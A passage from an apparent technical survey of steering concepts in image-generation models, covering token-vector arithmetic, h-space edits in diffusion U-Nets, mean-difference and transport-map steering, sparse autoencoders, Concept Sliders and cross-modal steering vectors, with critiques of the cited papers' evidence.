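Two directions added to the same noun can also affect each other. Age and make-up both worked when combined, but an older face with more make-up had far fewer wrinkles than one with less. This is realistic, and it is the same kind of interaction as the deer and the antlers, because how age looks depends on the make-up.

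### Taking a concept out

Subtraction seems easier than addition when the prompt names the concept, since we could delete the word. But a user who wants no glasses in the picture may not have written "glasses", and may want to keep the rest of what the prompt implies.

If the prompt names the concept, overwriting that word's own vector is not enough to remove it. Baumann and colleagues cite a finding from *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper on suppressing content, that other tokens also store information about the word. Information in CLIP flows forward, so the tokens after a word can carry information about it. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens. "A photo of a man with glasses" fills eight positions, counting the start marker, which leaves 69 for the end marker and the padding. These 69 tokens all come after "glasses", and any of them may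 still contain the concept once the word's own vector is erased.

A more thorough method removes a subspace from every token vector. One embeds several phrases for the unwanted concept, finds the projection $P$ onto their span, and replaces each vector $e_i$ with

$$e_i' = (I - P)\,e_i$$

Projecting out an unwanted concept also removes whatever it shares with the rest of the prompt. The image model can still generate the concept if the remaining words usually go with it. For example, a portrait of a librarian might still have glasses after "glasses" is projected out.

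The available numbers on isolation come from image classification, not image generation. Trager and colleagues compared their averages with Chuang and colleagues' projection method for removing biases from CLIP. In the first test, CLIP had to tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background could mislead it, and in the second, blond from dark hair regardless of a celebrity's sex. The worst group is the combination on which CLIP did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

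| Method | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | Hair, worst group | Hair, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 45.3% | 84.4% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| Orthogonal projection | 61.4% | 86.4% | 71.1% | 87.0% |
| Projection with calibration | 68.8% | 84.5% | 76.1% | 86.2% |
| Ideal words | 64.6% | 88.0% | 83.9% | 85.5% |

Projecting out the background helped with the birds, but projecting out sex did not help with hair, where the worst group lost 1.7 points. Calibration, which also pulls together the vectors of prompts that should mean the same thing, helped in both tests. To remove sex using ideal words, Trager and colleagues combined the prompt for each hair colour with each phrase for a man or a woman, embedded the combinations, and averaged the resulting vectors. I suspect this did better on hair because it uses "blond" as it appears next to "man" and next to "woman", while the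 projection uses only the vectors for men and women by themselves.

### Which adjective belongs to which noun

Additive embeddings have a problem with prompts that describe two objects. Suppose that the embedding were perfectly additive over words:

$$u = u_0 + u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{sphere}}$$

The sum is the same for "a red cube and a blue sphere" and for "a blue cube and a red sphere". An encoder like this treats the prompt as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and CLIP's pooled vector is known to have this weakness. Training does little to correct it, because the model can match a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere to its caption using only the words "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere", unless the swapped caption is also among the alternatives.

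The more additive a pooled vector is, the less information it can hold about which colour goes with which shape. This limitation doesn't affect ideal words when the prompt has only one object, and Trager and colleagues tried only single-object prompts in Stable Diffusion.

Separate token vectors can preserve which attribute belongs to which object. If the vector for "cube" also encodes "red" and the vector for "sphere" also encodes "blue", the embedding contains the pairing even when both vectors are sums. The single-noun experiments suggest that this often happens, since the model takes a subject's age from that subject's token. Yet the same models sometimes give one subject's attributes to another, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge, and this also affects their edits.

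The embedding probably lacks some of the pairing, and the image model probably fails to use some of what is there. In "a young man and an old woman", "woman" comes after both "young" and "old", so its vector may contain the wrong adjective. The vector for "man" cannot contain "old", which comes later. If the encoder were the only cause, attributes would leak mostly from earlier nouns to later ones. Leaks in the other direction would point to the image model, or to the end and padding tokens, whose vectors can draw on the whole prompt. Baumann and colleagues report that methods which intervene in the attention layers reduce the mix-ups substantially. This shows that the image model can keep attributes apart with some help, but not that the embedding contained the right pairing. A method that ties "red" to "cube" in the attention layers may get the pairing from elsewhere, such as the prompt's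 grammar.

### Token arithmetic outside diffusion models

*Attribute Token Arithmetic* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of the idea, uses Infinity, a visual autoregressive model. Infinity generates an image in 13 stages, starting with a very coarse version and adding progressively finer detail, whereas a diffusion model removes noise. But it also receives the prompt through cross-attention, as vectors from a frozen T5 encoder that a small network has adapted to the image model.

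They first tried plain subtraction, using the difference between "a fat" and "a" as a direction. They then learned a direction from one reference picture, say of a fat cat, by training two vectors. Added to the prompt "a cat on the ground", the first has to make the model reproduce the picture. The second has to do the same for "a fat cat on the ground". The first must therefore supply the fatness along with everything peculiar to this cat, and the second only the peculiarities. In their idealised account, the picture corresponds to a point $\phi$ and each prompt to an average $\mu$, so subtracting one vector from the other gives

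$$(\phi - \mu_{\text{cat}}) - (\phi - \mu_{\text{fat cat}}) = \mu_{\text{fat cat}} - \mu_{\text{cat}}$$

The individual cat cancels out. In one example, the remaining direction made a chair fat.

On 52 edits from a public benchmark, with another AI model as the judge, learning improved on subtraction only slightly:

| Direction | Matches the request | Image quality | Leaves a second attribute alone |
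|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted token vectors | 5.05 | 7.45 | 5.30 |
| Learned from one image | 5.37 | 7.58 | 5.46 |

Yang and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, and with 52 edits the last difference could easily be chance. Rewording the prompts, for example from "a cat" to "a kitty", lowered their image-preservation score from 0.895 to 0.864. Concept Sliders, a rival method that trains small changes to the weights, scored 0.879 on the same model, so rewording the prompts changed the score more than switching methods did.

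The vector also goes in a different place than it does in SDXL. Yang and colleagues add it to "a", the token before the noun. When they trained it on "cat" instead, the edit produced a different cat. Using "a" may work because T5's attention runs in both directions, so even "a" can carry information about the cat that follows. In CLIP, an "a" at the start of a prompt has the same vector whatever comes next. A method that works for one encoder may therefore fail on another, even if both contain usable directions.

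Edits at high strength produced artifacts and changed unrelated parts of the picture. Colour edits often failed too, although colour was the concept that worked best for Trager and colleagues in Stable Diffusion.

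## Can concepts be added and subtracted inside the network?

A change to a token's vector has to pass through the attention layers before it affects the picture, so its effect depends on the text encoder and on the other words in the prompt. One can instead add a vector to the image model's own activations. This doesn't require a prompt, and the first experiments used models that take no text input, most of them trained on faces.

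### The bottleneck and the asymmetric step

A U-Net shrinks its input to a small grid and then expands it again. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited the activations at the narrowest point, which they call h-space. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, studied a face model whose h-space has 512 numbers at each position of an 8 by 8 grid, or 32,768 in total, compared with 196,608 in the image. The network computes new h-space activations at every denoising step.

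Some information about the image bypasses the bottleneck through the U-Net's skip connections, which link its early layers directly to its late ones. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces, the swap exchanged sex and other high-level features but left the backgrounds in place. The architecture therefore helps keep an edit in h-space from changing other parts of the image.

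Kwon and colleagues use a deterministic sampler. At each step it estimates the clean image, then mixes that estimate with the predicted noise to get a slightly less noisy image:

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,P_t + D_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t}, \qquad D_t = \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon$$

The noise prediction $\epsilon$ appears in both terms with opposite signs. If an edit changes the prediction by $\delta$, the next image changes by

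$$\left(\sigma_{t-1} - \frac{\alpha_{t-1}\,\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\right)\delta$$

and the two parts nearly cancel. For example, with $\alpha_t = 0.700$ and $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.704$, the factor is about -0.008. Kwon and colleagues conclude that shifting both terms has a negligible effect. They therefore add the vector $\Delta h$ to the bottleneck only when computing $P_t$, and compute $D_t$ from the unedited activations. In the example this raises the factor to about -0.72, roughly 90 times as much.

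The cancellation argument does not show that changing the noise prediction in both terms has little effect on the image. The entire noise prediction enters each step with the same factor of -0.008, yet it produces the image over many steps. If an edit adds the same $\delta$ to the prediction at every step from the point where $\alpha_t = \sigma_t$ to the end, the small changes add up to a shift of exactly $-\delta$ in the final image, unless the network's later predictions counteract it. Classifier-free guidance and concept algebra change the prediction in both terms, and they clearly affect the image.

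Experiments on this point have given conflicting results. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) confirms that changing h-space in both terms made almost no difference to its images. Haas and colleagues found that the asymmetric step amplifies edits but that edits also work without it, and they dropped it because it needs two network evaluations per step instead of one. The asymmetry is probably best understood as a way to increase the effect of a small vector.

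### Four properties of h-space

To find a vector for smiling, Kwon and colleagues use CLIP. They compute the change $\Delta T$ in CLIP's text vector from "face" to "smiling face" and the change $\Delta I$ in its image vector from the original picture to the edited one. They then look for a $\Delta h$ that makes the two changes parallel by minimising

$$1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}$$

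plus a penalty on how much the picture changes overall. They claim four properties for the resulting vectors:

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same vector has the same effect on every image | Find a smile vector for one face and add it to other faces | The other faces smiled |
| Effects are linear | Scale a shift, reverse it, or add shifts for several attributes | The change grew with the scale, and combined attributes appeared together |
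| Edits keep the image realistic | Add a random vector as long as the smile vector | The faces changed little and stayed realistic |
| The vector is nearly the same at every step | Use one vector, averaged over images and steps, throughout | The results were almost identical for ordinary face edits |

For comparison, Kwon and colleagues also ran the first and third tests directly on the noise prediction, where the vectors distorted the images. The result of an edit therefore depends on the space in which the vector is applied as well as on its direction.

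The evidence for all four properties consists of sample images, and the evidence for linearity is also indirect. Optimising a vector for every step was slow, so Kwon and colleagues trained a small network to compute $\Delta h$ from the current activations and step. The scaled and combined edits use this network's output, which can differ from face to face, so they don't test whether multiples of one fixed vector work. Averaging the output over 20 faces gave almost the same pictures, so the output for a smile probably varies little between faces. For edits that take a face outside the training data, such as turning it into a Pixar character, they kept the separate output for each image to avoid small unexpected differences.

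In a user study, 80 people compared the h-space edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each attribute. For ordinary face attributes, 95 percent of the choices favoured the h-space edits. For targets outside the training data, such as a Pixar character or a Neanderthal, the share fell to 63 percent. A preference for how the edits look doesn't show that they are linear.

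Most of the methods described so far leave the early denoising steps alone to protect the layout, but Kwon and colleagues edit only those steps because the high-level content forms then. This may be safe for face models because every training photograph has the eyes and mouth in about the same place. The alignment also matters because a smile vector has a separate value at each of the 64 grid positions, so it can only transfer to another image if the mouth is in the same part of the frame.

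### Directions from data

Haas and colleagues found directions without CLIP. Their first method was principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They generated many faces, saved the bottleneck activations at every step, and computed the components for each step separately. Adding the first few components to the activations for new faces changed the pose, sex, age or smile. Random vectors of the same length had only minor effects, and longer ones quickly ruined the image.

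The components come without labels, so a person has to look at the edited images and name each one. A component may also mix two attributes that vary together. The components were harder to interpret for models trained on churches and bedrooms, as expected if the method relies on aligned images.

Their second method finds directions for one image. It looks for the small changes in $h_t$ that alter the noise prediction most. To first order, a change $v$ alters the prediction by $J_t v$, where

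$$J_t = \frac{\partial\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

so the best directions are the leading right singular vectors of $J_t$. With a mask, the search can consider only the change in one region, such as the eyes. The resulting directions opened and closed eyes or raised eyebrows, which the principal components did not, and they had similar effects on other faces.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, train the directions instead. Their system shifts an image by a random amount in one of $K$ directions, and a second network predicts the direction and size of the shift from the original and shifted images. Training rewards directions whose effects are easy to tell apart, but these need not match the concepts people have words for. At first, training produced shifts that turned every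 handwritten digit into the same meaningless pattern, so Zhang and colleagues added a third network that penalises unrealistic images.

If labels are available, there is a simpler way. Haas and colleagues used a classifier to label generated faces for 40 attributes, picked the faces with the highest and lowest scores for one attribute, and took the average difference in their bottleneck activations:

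$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

A few labelled faces were enough to compute a smile vector, which is the average difference in activations between faces with and without a smile. Computing the vector from the starting noise instead took more than 200 labelled faces. The average difference includes everything that distinguishes the two groups, so if the faces with glasses are older than those without, the glasses vector will also add age.

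### Removing one attribute's direction from another's

To correct for this, Haas and colleagues remove the part of the glasses vector $v_1$ that lies along the age vector $v_2$:

$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{v_2 \cdot v_2}\,v_2$$

For several unwanted attributes, they put the vectors in the columns of a matrix $V$ and used $v = \left(I - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top\right)v_0$. They tested this on five attributes, using CLIP to measure how much each edit changed each attribute, and averaged the results over ten runs of 100 faces.

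| Edit | Intended effect, original vector | Largest side effect | Intended effect, corrected vector | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (sex) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (sex) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Sex | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (sex) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

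With the original vectors, three of the five edits changed another attribute more than the intended one. After the correction, none did, but the edits for age and sex also became weaker. The remaining side effects were still far from zero. The effect of the glasses edit on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, so a vector can evidently produce hats even when it is perpendicular to the hat vector.

A small calculation shows one way in which the correction can fail. Let the first coordinate of an activation control glasses and the second control age. Suppose that people with glasses tend to be older, so that the average difference for glasses is (1, 0.5) and the one for age is (0.5, 1). The correction then gives

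$$(1,\ 0.5) - \frac{1}{1.25}\,(0.5,\ 1) = (0.6,\ -0.3)$$

This vector adds glasses but also makes the person younger. A correct glasses vector would be a multiple of (1, 0), and the formula gives one only if the age vector has no glasses component. Both vectors come from the same faces, so the correlation that contaminates one is likely to contaminate the other.

### Mean differences in text-to-image models

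Kwon and colleagues left latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion to future work, and noted that their method seldom changed the overall style or objects at the edge of the picture. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) has since used h-space to study artists' styles in a latent diffusion model. It reports that the activations for different artists form separate clusters at every noise level tested. This shows that the style can be read from the activations, but does not by itself show whether adding a vector changes only the style.

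With a text-to-image model, prompts can take the place of labelled faces. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, use pairs that differ in one concept, such as "a picture of a man" and "a picture of a man, baroque style". They generate an image from each and save the outputs of the cross-attention layers. For layer $i$ and step $t$, they average over all image positions and all pairs and subtract:

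$$s_{it} = \overline{\mathrm{ca}}_{it}^{\,+} - \overline{\mathrm{ca}}_{it}^{\,-}$$

They then scale the result to unit length. Averaging over positions removes layout from the vector, so it doesn't need aligned images the way a smile vector in h-space does. But a concept such as "on the left" mostly disappears in the average.

One could add a fixed multiple of $s_{it}$ at every position. The authors of *EquiSteer* (2026) describe this version, in which a positive multiple strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it, and they extend it to reducing social bias. Gaintseva and colleagues are mainly interested in removal, and they let the amount depend on how much of the concept is present. If $c$ is the layer's output at one position, they compute

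$$c' = c - \beta\,\max(s \cdot c,\ 0)\,s$$

In a picture of Snoopy, the dot product was high where Snoopy was and low elsewhere. In a picture of Pikachu or a dog, it was low everywhere. The edit therefore needs no mask to limit it to the part of the picture that shows Snoopy.

With $\beta = 1$, this would apply concept algebra's orthogonal projection to activations, setting the concept's component to zero. Gaintseva and colleagues use $\beta = 2$, which reverses the component, so a Snoopy component of 3 becomes -3. They say they chose this value because a reflection preserves the vector's length, and they found that smaller values of $\beta$ removed less of the concept.

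If the whole concept lay along $s$ and zero meant that it was absent, $\beta = 1$ should have been enough. So either the layers hold some of the concept in other directions, or $s \cdot c$ is typically below zero in a picture without the concept.

The CASteer paper tested removal on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For nudity, the vectors were computed from 210 pairs of prompts, and images were generated from 4,703 prompts, most of which tend to produce inappropriate content. A detector found 646 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images and 7 in those made with CASteer. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text, fell only from 31.3 to 31.1. But with a vector averaged over seven broad categories, such as hate and violence, the share of images that a classifier flagged fell only from 49 to 26 percent. A category like hate may take too many visual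 forms for one direction to capture.

The test on artists' styles gives more evidence about isolation. Gaintseva and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style and measured the effect on pictures in the styles of Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh in 25 percent of the pictures meant to be in his style, down from 95 percent before the edit. For the other artists, the figure fell from 95 to 86 percent. By LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, the Van Gogh pictures changed by 0.44 and the others by 0.30. So the other artists' styles mostly survived, but their pictures still changed about two thirds as much as the Van Gogh pictures.

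The vectors also transferred between models. SDXL has a distilled version, SDXL-Turbo, which needs only one to four steps to make an image (*Concept Acupuncturist*, 2026). Gaintseva and colleagues computed vectors from a single step of SDXL-Turbo and used them at every step of the full SDXL. This fits the fourth property that Kwon and colleagues claimed, and contrasts with concept algebra, which finds a new direction at every step.

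### Transport maps

Adding a mean difference moves every activation by the same amount, so it gives the wrong result if the concept changes the activations' spread as well as their average. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) learn a map that adjusts both.

They collect activations without the concept and with it, and average each one over the tokens of a sample. For each coordinate separately, they sort the two sets of values, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fit a straight line:

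$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta, \qquad \min_{\omega,\beta}\ \sum_i \left(b_{(i)} - \omega\,a_{(i)} - \beta\right)^2$$

Here $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the sorted values. Suppose one coordinate takes the values 0, 1 and 2 without the concept and 4, 7 and 10 with it. The fit is $T(a) = 3a + 4$, which reproduces the second set exactly. (The solution printed in their paper divides by the wrong sum of squares and would give a slope of 1/3.) Adding the mean difference of 6 instead gives 6, 7 and 8, which have the right average but a third of the spread.

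The difference matters more for removal. Subtracting 6 from 4, 7 and 10 gives -2, 1 and 4. The coordinate was never as low as -2 or as high as 4 without the concept, and later layers may not handle those values well. The fitted map back gives 0, 1 and 2. As a further precaution, Rodríguez and colleagues leave an activation unchanged during removal if it falls outside the range they observed while fitting the map.

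If the two spreads are equal, $\omega$ is 1 and the map reduces to adding the mean difference. Rodríguez and colleagues show that several steering methods for language models are special cases of this kind. They also fit the maps one layer after another, since an edit in one layer changes the input to the next.

The user sets the strength with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$T(a, \lambda) = (1 - \lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

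At a strength of 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the activations match the target set. A multiple of a mean difference has no such natural upper limit. However, the scale describes the activations, so a strength of 0.5 may not give a picture that looks half changed.

Rodríguez and colleagues used the same maps in language models and in text-to-image models, where they controlled styles and suppressed named concepts. The best place to apply the maps seems to depend on the model. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), they applied them to the outputs of normalisation layers in one language model and of projection matrices in another.

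Transport maps don't isolate a concept, because they are fitted to every difference between the two sets. If the pictures with the concept also tend to be darker, the map will darken the picture being edited. When each coordinate is fitted separately, the map can stretch the activations along the coordinate axes, but it can't reproduce a change in how two coordinates vary together.

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, go a step further and let the scaling and the offset depend on the prompt. They train a small network that turns the prompt into a short code, from which each layer computes its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the change

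$$\Delta h = s\,f(t)\,\big(\gamma \odot \tilde h + \beta\big)$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised activation, $s$ is the strength, and $f(t)$ suppresses the edit in the early steps. Codes with more than 16 numbers gave no significant improvement.

Their comparison with a single fixed direction bears on the linear hypothesis. The direction was taken from their own trained edits, and when it preserved the original content as well as those edits did, it achieved about 69 percent of the shift towards the target style. A fixed direction therefore captures much of a style, and the rest depends on the prompt or on the activations. Content preservation and style shift were both measured with CLIP, and a direction trained for the purpose might have done better.

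### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods need someone to choose a concept first or to name a direction afterwards, usually a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions at once from unlabelled activations. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned directions $d_k$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k\,d_k, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + c)$$

Training lowers the error of this approximation while keeping nearly all the $z_k$ at zero. If training succeeds, each $d_k$ stands for something a person can recognise. One can then steer the model by adding a multiple of $d_k$ to the sum or by removing $z_k d_k$ from it.

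A sparse autoencoder usually has more directions than the activation has coordinates, so they can't all be perpendicular. It separates concepts through sparsity rather than through the right angles used in concept algebra. Two directions may overlap, as long as the autoencoder can still identify the few that are present in a given activation.

In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov and colleagues applied the method to SDXL-Turbo. With a single denoising step, each image has only one set of activations, so there are no changes between steps to model. They trained one autoencoder for each of several U-Net blocks and found that one block mainly controlled composition, another local details, and a third colour, lighting and style. Without retraining, the directions also worked in SDXL-Turbo with four steps and in the full SDXL.

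This specialisation could help isolate edits, since an edit in the block for colour and style is less likely to move objects. It may also explain why adding a mean difference has side effects. The step from "a man" to "a man, baroque style" might be the sum of separate directions for a dark background, warm light and period clothing. An autoencoder can separate these directions, so a user can add the warm light without the clothing.

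Nobody can choose in advance which directions a sparse autoencoder will learn, so a concept may have no direction of its own or may be split over several. Gaintseva and colleagues criticise this lack of control and add that sparse autoencoders are unstable and take a lot of training. *Concept Acupuncturist* uses sparse autoencoders for erasure, which a later section covers.

### Directions in the weights

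An activation edit can sometimes become a permanent part of the model. In SDXL, each cross-attention block ends by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. If the edit is a projection or reflection without the maximum in the formula, and the vector $s$ is the same at every step, Gaintseva and colleagues can build it into that matrix:

$$W' = (I - \beta\,s s^\top)\,W$$

The altered model then needs no extra computation.

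Other methods learn the change to the weights directly. The usual form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. In the simplest case these are a column $b$ and a row $a^\top$, and the layer computes

$$(W + \alpha\,b\,a^\top)\,h = W h + \alpha\,(a \cdot h)\,b$$

So the weight change adds the direction $b$ to the layer's output, like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. A higher-rank change adds several such directions, and the strength of each depends on the input in its own way.

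Concept Sliders, which Gandikota and other colleagues introduced in 2023, are LoRA changes trained to represent one concept. The user names a target concept $c$, such as "person", and two opposite values of an attribute, such as "very old" and "very young". The edited model should make images more probable if they look old and less probable if they look young:

$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p(c_+ \mid x)}{p(c_- \mid x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

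By Bayes' rule, the gradient of the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the scores for $c_+$ and $c_-$. The noise prediction of the altered model should therefore be

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) + \eta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_-)\big)$$

Training freezes the original weights $\theta$ and adjusts only the two thin matrices until the altered model's prediction for $c$ matches $\epsilon^*$. The target is an ordinary score difference, so a slider stores in the weights what the methods in the earlier sections recompute at each step. The two values can also be combined with a list of attributes to preserve, such as races, to counter correlation, as discussed in the section on correlated concepts.

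After training, the user changes $\alpha$ to make people older or younger, with negative values for the reverse, and can add several sliders together. The weights are linear in $\alpha$, but the images need not be. In a network with just two linear layers, $W_1$ and $W_2$, that a slider changes by $\alpha D_1$ and $\alpha D_2$, the output for an input $h$ is

$$W_2 W_1 h + \alpha\,(D_2 W_1 + W_2 D_1)\,h + \alpha^2 D_2 D_1 h$$

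The last term is small for small $\alpha$ but grows with $\alpha^2$. When a user combines two sliders, the same multiplication produces terms that involve both, so they can interfere even if each works well alone.

Wu and Summa observed something like this when they scaled a LoRA change for the Art Nouveau style. The original content deteriorated sharply between multipliers of 0.75 and 1.0, and at 1.5 further scaling no longer reliably strengthened the style. The effect of their own activation edits grew steadily over the range they tested. But the LoRA was trained on paintings with the usual objective rather than a slider's, so the result doesn't show how far a Concept Slider can be scaled.

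Dravid and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, asked whether whole models form a linear space. They fine-tuned more than 60,000 copies of a diffusion model, each on pictures of a different person, using small LoRA changes. They treated each copy's LoRA weights as the coordinates of a point, applied principal component analysis to the points, and kept the subspace spanned by the leading components.

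A random point in this subspace gives a model of a person who doesn't exist. To find a direction for an attribute such as a beard, Dravid and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish the weights for bearded people from the others. Moving a model's weights perpendicular to the classifier's boundary gave the person a beard in whatever scene the prompt described. They could also search the subspace for a model that reproduces the person in a single photograph.

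These edits are more durable than edits to the activations because they change the model of a person instead of one picture. They also move the model along the same direction that a classifier uses to detect the attribute. As the first section explained, the direction that detects an attribute can differ from the one that changes it, so the success of these edits is evidence that one direction can do both in this space. This evidence again comes from faces, where the attributes are well defined and labelled examples are plentiful. Models fine-tuned on assorted objects or styles may not form a comparable subspace.

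### Vectors that work on both text and images

In a text-to-image diffusion model, the text encoder and the image network have separate weights, and their vectors usually have different numbers of dimensions, so a steering vector from one can't be added to the other. That experiment is possible in some newer models, which generate both text and images with a single network. These models produce an image one token at a time, as they do text, rather than by diffusion.

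Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested three of them: UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 pairs of images that an editing model had altered in opposite directions. They computed one steering vector from the sentences and another from the images, each again the mean difference, scaled to unit length. They then added each vector to the activations while the model generated text or images.

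Another AI model compared each steered output with an unsteered one and judged which showed more of the concept. Zeng and colleagues averaged the success rate over a range of steering strengths to get a score between 0 and 1. They divided the transferred vector's score by the score of the vector from the same medium, so a ratio of 1 means the two steer equally well.

When UniAR's middle layers were edited, vectors from text recovered 84 percent of the effect on images, and vectors from images recovered 74 percent of the effect on text. Emotion transferred well in both directions. Size transferred from text to images but poorly from images to text, where the ratio averaged 0.32 across the three models.

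The average ratios for transfer from text to images were 1.10 for Emu3.5 and 1.20 for Liquid, so in these models sentences are a better source of vectors for steering images than images are. Both ratios are higher than UniAR's, but the transferred vectors had a much lower score to match. Image vectors scored only 0.44 on images in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, compared with 0.83 in UniAR.

Steering between left and right mostly failed. The only moderate success was in UniAR, when a vector computed from images was used to steer images. The method may partly explain the failure. Zeng and colleagues computed the vector by averaging over all positions in an image, then added it equally to every position, but moving an object to the left requires different changes on the two sides of the picture.

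Some vectors affected the other medium even though the concept barely exists there. A vector for formal rather than colloquial language made people in images wear more formal clothes. A vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter texts and express uncertainty. The vectors for the same concept also tended to point in similar directions in both media, and the more similar their directions were, the better they transferred.

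This is good causal evidence that adding a vector changes a concept, since the outputs differ only because of the vector. It is weak evidence that the vector changes only that concept, because the judge just had to pick the happier of two pictures. An edit that also changed the person's age would have scored just as well. The judge's agreement with people was moderate to good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

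## Does a straight line pass through the intermediate states of a concept?

Adding half of the vector that turns straight hair into curly hair may not give wavy hair. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Straight hair is at (0, 0), curly hair is at (2, 0), and wavy hair is at (1, 1) because it has long, loose bends that the other two lack. The vector (2, 0) turns straight hair into curly hair, but half of it leads to (1, 0), which is as far from wavy hair as it is from straight or curly hair. The later layers may rarely receive such an activation, so they might turn it into straight hair, curly hair or something unnatural.

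Most of the evidence so far isn't relevant to whether a straight line passes through a concept's intermediate states. For example, a judge who picks the happier of two pictures can't tell from them whether the face would pass through a faint smile on its way to a laugh.

### Five levels of one concept

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. For each concept, they wrote a prompt with a gap and filled it with five ordered levels. The levels for hair were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily, and those for age were preteen, teenage, young adult, middle-aged and elderly. They generated all five images from the same starting noise so that little else would differ.

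FLUX.1 divides an image into 4,096 patches and represents each patch as a vector of 3,072 numbers. The vectors pass through 57 blocks, and each block adds an update to each vector. Butt and colleagues studied the updates from block 18 because, in their sample images, removing these updates also removed the curls, expression or season specified in the prompt.

They averaged the updates for each level and compared the step from the first level to level $k$ with the step from the first level to the last. Writing $\mu_k$ for the average at level $k$, and $v$ for the unit vector that points from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_5$, the natural way to measure the deviation is

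$$\rho_k = \frac{\|d_k - (d_k \cdot v)\,v\|}{\|d_k\|}, \qquad d_k = \mu_k - \mu_1$$

This residual is 0 if the level lies on the line and 1 if the step to it is perpendicular to the line. For the wavy hair in the example, it is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Butt and colleagues report residuals above 0.4 at every intermediate level of every concept, and typically above 0.7.

The images also changed unevenly as Butt and colleagues increased the strength of a fixed steering vector. Hair stayed straight at first, then suddenly curled, and a young face suddenly became elderly. This finding is separate from the residuals, because an image could jump even along a perfectly straight path if a later layer responded only above some threshold.

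### What a residual of 0.7 means

According to the paper, a residual of 0.7 means that at most 30 percent of the step to an intermediate level lies along the line. This is correct if the residual is a ratio of squared lengths. If instead the perpendicular part is 0.7 of the step's length, Pythagoras' theorem gives $\sqrt{1 - 0.49}$, or 71 percent, along the line. The name "residual norm" suggests lengths, but the correction for noise subtracts "energy", which usually means squares.

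| | If 0.7 is a ratio of lengths | If 0.7 is a ratio of squared lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the step and the line | 44° | 57° |
| Part of the step's length along the line | 71% | 55% |
| Residual for five unrelated levels | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The last row shows, for comparison, what would happen if the five levels had no order and each had its own direction, perpendicular to the others and equally long. Any three levels would form an equilateral triangle, so the step to each intermediate level would be at 60 degrees to the line. The reported residuals are not far below what such unrelated levels would give, especially if the residuals are ratios of squares. A large residual therefore shows that the levels are not on a line, but it doesn't show that they form a smooth curve. The evidence for a curve comes from plots of the two main directions of variation, in which the levels follow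 a bent path.

The wording of the prompts alone could produce large residuals, because each level has its own word with its own associations. For example, "coily" mostly describes Black people's hair, but here it appears in a prompt for "a young white woman". If every word added its own small vector, the levels would scatter around the line even if the model represented curliness as a single number. Butt and colleagues used one phrase per level, but one could check this by writing several phrases for each level and measuring how far apart they are, or by giving ages as numbers, so that the prompts differ only in a digit or two.

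Some of the concepts were also unlikely to lie on a line. The seasons ran from spring to deep winter and the times of day from the blue hour to night, so both sequences covered much of a cycle. The expressions ran from sobbing through neutral to laughing, and sobbing and laughing faces both have an open mouth and screwed-up eyes, which a neutral face lacks.

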